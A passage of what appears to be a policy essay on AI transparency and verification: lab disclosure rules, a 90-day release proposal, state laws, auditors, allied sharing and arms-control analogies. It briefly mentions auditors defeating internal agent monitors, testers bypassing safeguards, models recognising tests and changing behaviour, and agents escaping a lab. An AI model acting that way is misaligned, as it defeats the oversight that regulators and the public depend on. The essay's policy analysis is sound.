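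| Governance | Who has access; forbidden uses; responses to incidents | Shows who controls the most powerful models | Exposes poor procedures; may discourage companies from looking for problems | Publish summaries and keep detailed reviews confidential |

Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. They would start with four questions they consider low-risk: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and how many changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

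Answering the question about abilities would reveal the most about who leads, but it is probably riskier than Charnock and colleagues suggest, because news of a large jump in hacking ability could attract thieves and spur rivals. A broad answer, such as "three to six months ahead of our public models", would reveal less and still give the public most of the information it needs.

Companies have already disclosed some information of this kind. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive, and that the company had spent 24 hours testing the model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely.

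### Patel's 90-day release rule

Patel's proposal, published on 2 December 2026, would give the public access to the models themselves. It amends Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

The rule would not force companies to release every model. They could take as long as they needed to build safeguards, and they could block the public version from doing frontier AI research. Patel expects the rule to expose faults that researchers could then fix, alert governments to what AI can do, and prevent one company from gaining too much power. It would also make the lead easier to measure, because outsiders could test any model used to help build new ones.

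Some people object that the best unreleased models are already too dangerous to release, because a determined user could get round the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company with such weak safeguards should not trust the model to build its successor either. This reply is persuasive if the danger is a model with harmful goals of its own, but less so if the danger is a malicious user with an obedient model. A company can vet a few thousand employees but not hundreds of millions of customers, and with that many users, a safeguard that fails once in a million attempts would fail often.

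Another objection is that rivals could copy the model through distillation as soon as it was released. Patel suggests that the public version refuse to do AI research, which would stop rivals from using it directly as a researcher. They could still copy its skill at programming and mathematics, which would help them do AI research themselves. An American waiting period also wouldn't bind foreign companies, which could learn from the models released because of it.

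The rule would be hard to enforce. Companies can retrain internal models continuously, so it isn't always clear when one model ends and its successor begins. A model can also contribute indirectly, by writing training data or finding errors in code. Inspectors would need to see records of which models employees used and for what.

Companies would probably resist as well. A draft executive order on AI would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. President Trump delayed signing after the industry objected, and the version he signed in June 2026 allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

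Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers such waits too short. Häggström wants development to stop and is scathing about the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment. Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six 90-day waits about a year and a half, though work with older models would continue during them.

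### Disclosing flaws in software and encryption

When a government learns of a security flaw, it can protect the product's users by telling the manufacturer, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. American agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017.

An agency that finds a flaw that is not publicly known reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other agencies. They have five working days to declare an interest. A board with members from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security then considers how widely people use the affected product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If the members can't agree, they vote. If they choose disclosure, the agency normally tells the manufacturer within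 seven working days. If they choose secrecy, they reconsider the decision every year.

Secrecy can cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years, and told the company only after someone stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Many organisations did not install it, so two months later the WannaCry attack was able to use the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

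Outsiders can't tell how often the board chooses secrecy, because the government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but not how many it kept secret. The rules also allow agencies to honour confidentiality agreements with companies and foreign partners, so a flaw that an AI company reports in confidence might never reach the board.

*The Coming CRQC Blackout* proposes an equivalent process for quantum code-breaking, with published criteria and a bias towards telling defenders what they need to know to replace their encryption in time. Ivezic, its author, runs a consultancy that would gain if organisations replaced their encryption sooner. But he is right that the government will need some procedure. He reports that an executive order of June 2026 will require certain contractors to tell the government about cryptographic vulnerabilities, so it will soon know about more of them.

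The existing process would need substantial changes. Microsoft can fix a flaw in Windows itself within weeks, but a better way to break RSA affects everyone who uses RSA, and replacing it takes years. The board would therefore need options between publishing the method and saying nothing. It could announce which encryption to replace and by when, as the NSA partly did in December 2026, and set a date for reconsidering whether to publish the rest. The board would also need a chair from outside the NSA, because otherwise the NSA would help run the process that decides whether it may keep its own methods of attack.

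### What developers must tell regulators

A regulator needs to know which dangerous abilities a company's unreleased models have, whether the company is following its own safety rules, and whether anything has gone wrong. The main laws now require companies to disclose some of this.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Duties that reach unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Regular confidential summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
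| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Quarterly confidential summaries; incidents within 72 hours; registration of developers |
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; EU officials have had powers to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | A general safety framework; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days; a detailed report only when a model goes on the market |
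| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Internal monitoring and outside audits, with first deadlines on 31 December |

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only employees use. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish. They must also send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's emergency office, normally every three months.

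State rules are still developing. California released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi expects California's choices to influence regulation elsewhere. There is no equivalent federal law. At the end of September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposed one and that Congress was at an impasse.

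Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how these rules treat internal models, one of which is unclear scope. California's and New York's laws refer to models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but don't define the word. The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts scientific research, and its introductory text exempts some models used only for internal processes. A company that uses a model to build other models could argue that it is just doing research.

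Another gap is that the state laws require summaries only once a quarter and don't specify which changes require an earlier update, even though a company can change an internal model every day. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 between summaries.

The last gap is that regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist. California and New York receive summaries without the test results behind them, and have no independent way to check them. A proposed federal bill would let officials demand code and even model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant, and with drugs, where companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

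Charnock and colleagues agree that a developer could understate its risks, but think it has little reason to, because a misleading statement would remain on record. That record is a weak safeguard if nobody outside the company ever learns the truth. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also miss a leading model if a company found a much more efficient training method, which is the kind of advance that companies keep secret.

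Reports to regulators can also leak. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' assessments of their own weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything, but a collection of every leading developer's internal risk reports would be an obvious target. Regulators could reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive evidence at the company's offices and keeping only their conclusions.

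### Employees who report concerns

Employees can tell a regulator what a company has left out of its report. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give employees a way to report these concerns anonymously within the company.

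The law protects fewer people than its supporters wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The special protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on ordinary employment law. The law doesn't cover conversations with journalists, such as those behind the November reports about dangerous unreleased models. It also can't authorise anyone to reveal classified information, which matters more as more AI employees get clearances.

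Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's RAISE Act. In Europe, a general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These protections need not endanger trade secrets. An employee can tell an official that a company ignored a failed safety test without explaining how it trained the model. Protecting more employees would therefore do companies little harm if the officials who receive reports can keep them confidential.

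### Outside auditors

An auditor can check claims that a regulator has to take on trust, but only with access to the models, the staff, and the records of how employees use the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies go further and admit "embedded evaluators with employee-like access". Anthropic has begun working with some.

The White House accord commits six companies to outside assessment: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that the administration announced no means of enforcement. The accord had no deadlines until early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable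 for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for auditing by signing a contract.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped design, or could limit the audit to minor risks. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from strict rules about who may do them, but there is good reason for concern. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that hid the company's debts. Enron collapsed the following year.

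An auditor with real access can find things the company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. A list of such weaknesses would be valuable to a thief, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas between them, even unintentionally. Companies can require auditors to sign confidentiality agreements, work on company computers and use separate teams for competing clients. They can also remove secrets from the published report, but this can leave readers with little evidence, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's study did.

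Better access may not be enough as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and concludes that disclosure works well when the obstacle is a trade secret, but not when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. The comparison relies on one analyst's ratings. Even so, if a model can tell when it is being tested, auditors could see everything the company has and still be wrong about what the model would do.

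### Allied governments

Allies need to know which attacks new models make possible, which encryption to replace, and whether they can rely on American systems. *The Coming CRQC Blackout* describes how the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to shut off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide. The order took effect within hours, and an ally whose hospitals or army depended on those models would want more warning.

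Sharing with an ally can lead to a leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team on the American atomic bomb project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. An allied government may also want to use a secret attack itself, or to help a domestic company that competes with the American developers. But refusing to share has drawbacks too. In 1946, before Fuchs was exposed, Congress cut off almost all nuclear cooperation with Britain, which built its own bomb anyway and tested it in 1952. The two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958.

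Intelligence agencies limit these risks by forbidding recipients to pass on information without the supplier's permission. AI testing offers another method, because an ally can examine a system without owning it. Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers try non-public versions of their safeguards, and the testers found ways to bypass them, which the companies then blocked. Britain learned how well the safeguards worked without receiving the models' weights.

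Few allies have testers as skilled as Britain's. The rest have to rely on what the United States or Britain tells them, even though their banks use the same encryption and face the same hackers.

### Why arms control is rare

A state needs to know whether its rival is keeping an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this need is the main obstacle to arms control, because inspections that reveal enough to expose cheating can also help the other side win a war. If no inspection can expose cheating without creating too much danger, there will be no deal, even if both countries would prefer to spend less on arms.

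Suppose a country would gain 30 by cheating undetected, but would lose 20 if inspectors caught it. Inspections deter cheating only if inspectors would catch it more than 60% of the time. Suppose also that the agreement would save each country 10 in weapons spending. If inspections that thorough would reveal secrets worth 15, both countries will refuse. If a less intrusive method works equally well and reveals secrets worth 4, both gain 6 from a deal.

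Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three cases: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. A government that feared attack had reason to obstruct the inspectors even where it had no weapons left to hide.

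The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements when they could check compliance with little intrusion. A 1972 agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count without anyone entering the other country. Under a 1987 treaty, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspectors could check what left through the gate but didn't see how the factory made it.

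### Counting chips, inspecting data centres and testing models

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Disclosing the total would also reveal little about how anyone trains a model. But a full Chinese count would show the United States how many chips smugglers had delivered and how many Huawei could make, which would help American officials tighten export controls. An agreement on chip counts would therefore be easier to reach if the United States offered to relax some controls in return, which Amodei opposes.

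A count also doesn't show what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a small record of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of its work. They would need to examine only a sample. If 5% of a data centre's chips were doing forbidden training, checking 90 at random would find at least one of them with probability

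1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99%

whether the data centre had ten thousand chips or a million. The method can't find chips that a country never declared.

Visits to data centres could help with that, but they reveal more. Inspectors would learn where the power and cooling equipment is, which would help a saboteur, and might see how a company connects its chips. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention raise a similar problem, and the treaty lets a country cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer screens during some of them. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise measure its electricity use and check equipment at the gate without going into the rooms where employees work.

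Testing models would reveal the most. A rival allowed to question an unreleased model would learn how capable it was and could train its own model on the answers, while the developer would learn from the questions which abilities the rival feared. The developer could also submit a weaker model than its best. A jointly built test machine that reported only whether the model passed would solve some of these problems, but each side would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the machine. Zero-knowledge proofs are not yet a practical substitute.

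The easiest things to verify are the least closely connected to the lead. The two countries could verify an agreement to limit the size of data centres, partly by satellite, but better training methods would gradually weaken it. An agreement to limit what models can do would address the danger directly, but would require inspections that neither country is likely to accept at present.

### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

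The talks have so far avoided this problem by not requiring inspections. In September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the meeting.

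None of the announced measures limits what either country may build or lets either check the other's chips, data centres or unreleased models. Even the reported agreement on military decisions would be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't tell from a weapon's behaviour whether a person approved the attack.

The incident channel is more promising. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent collisions between their warships and on a way to discuss incidents. The agreement worked for years without inspections because both navies wanted to avoid accidents. Rival governments today would also want a quick warning if a swarm of AI agents escaped from a laboratory and began attacking computers abroad. But the warning would reveal that the laboratory had agents capable of doing that. The government sending it would have to decide, probably within hours, how much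 to say about a model whose existence it might never have acknowledged.
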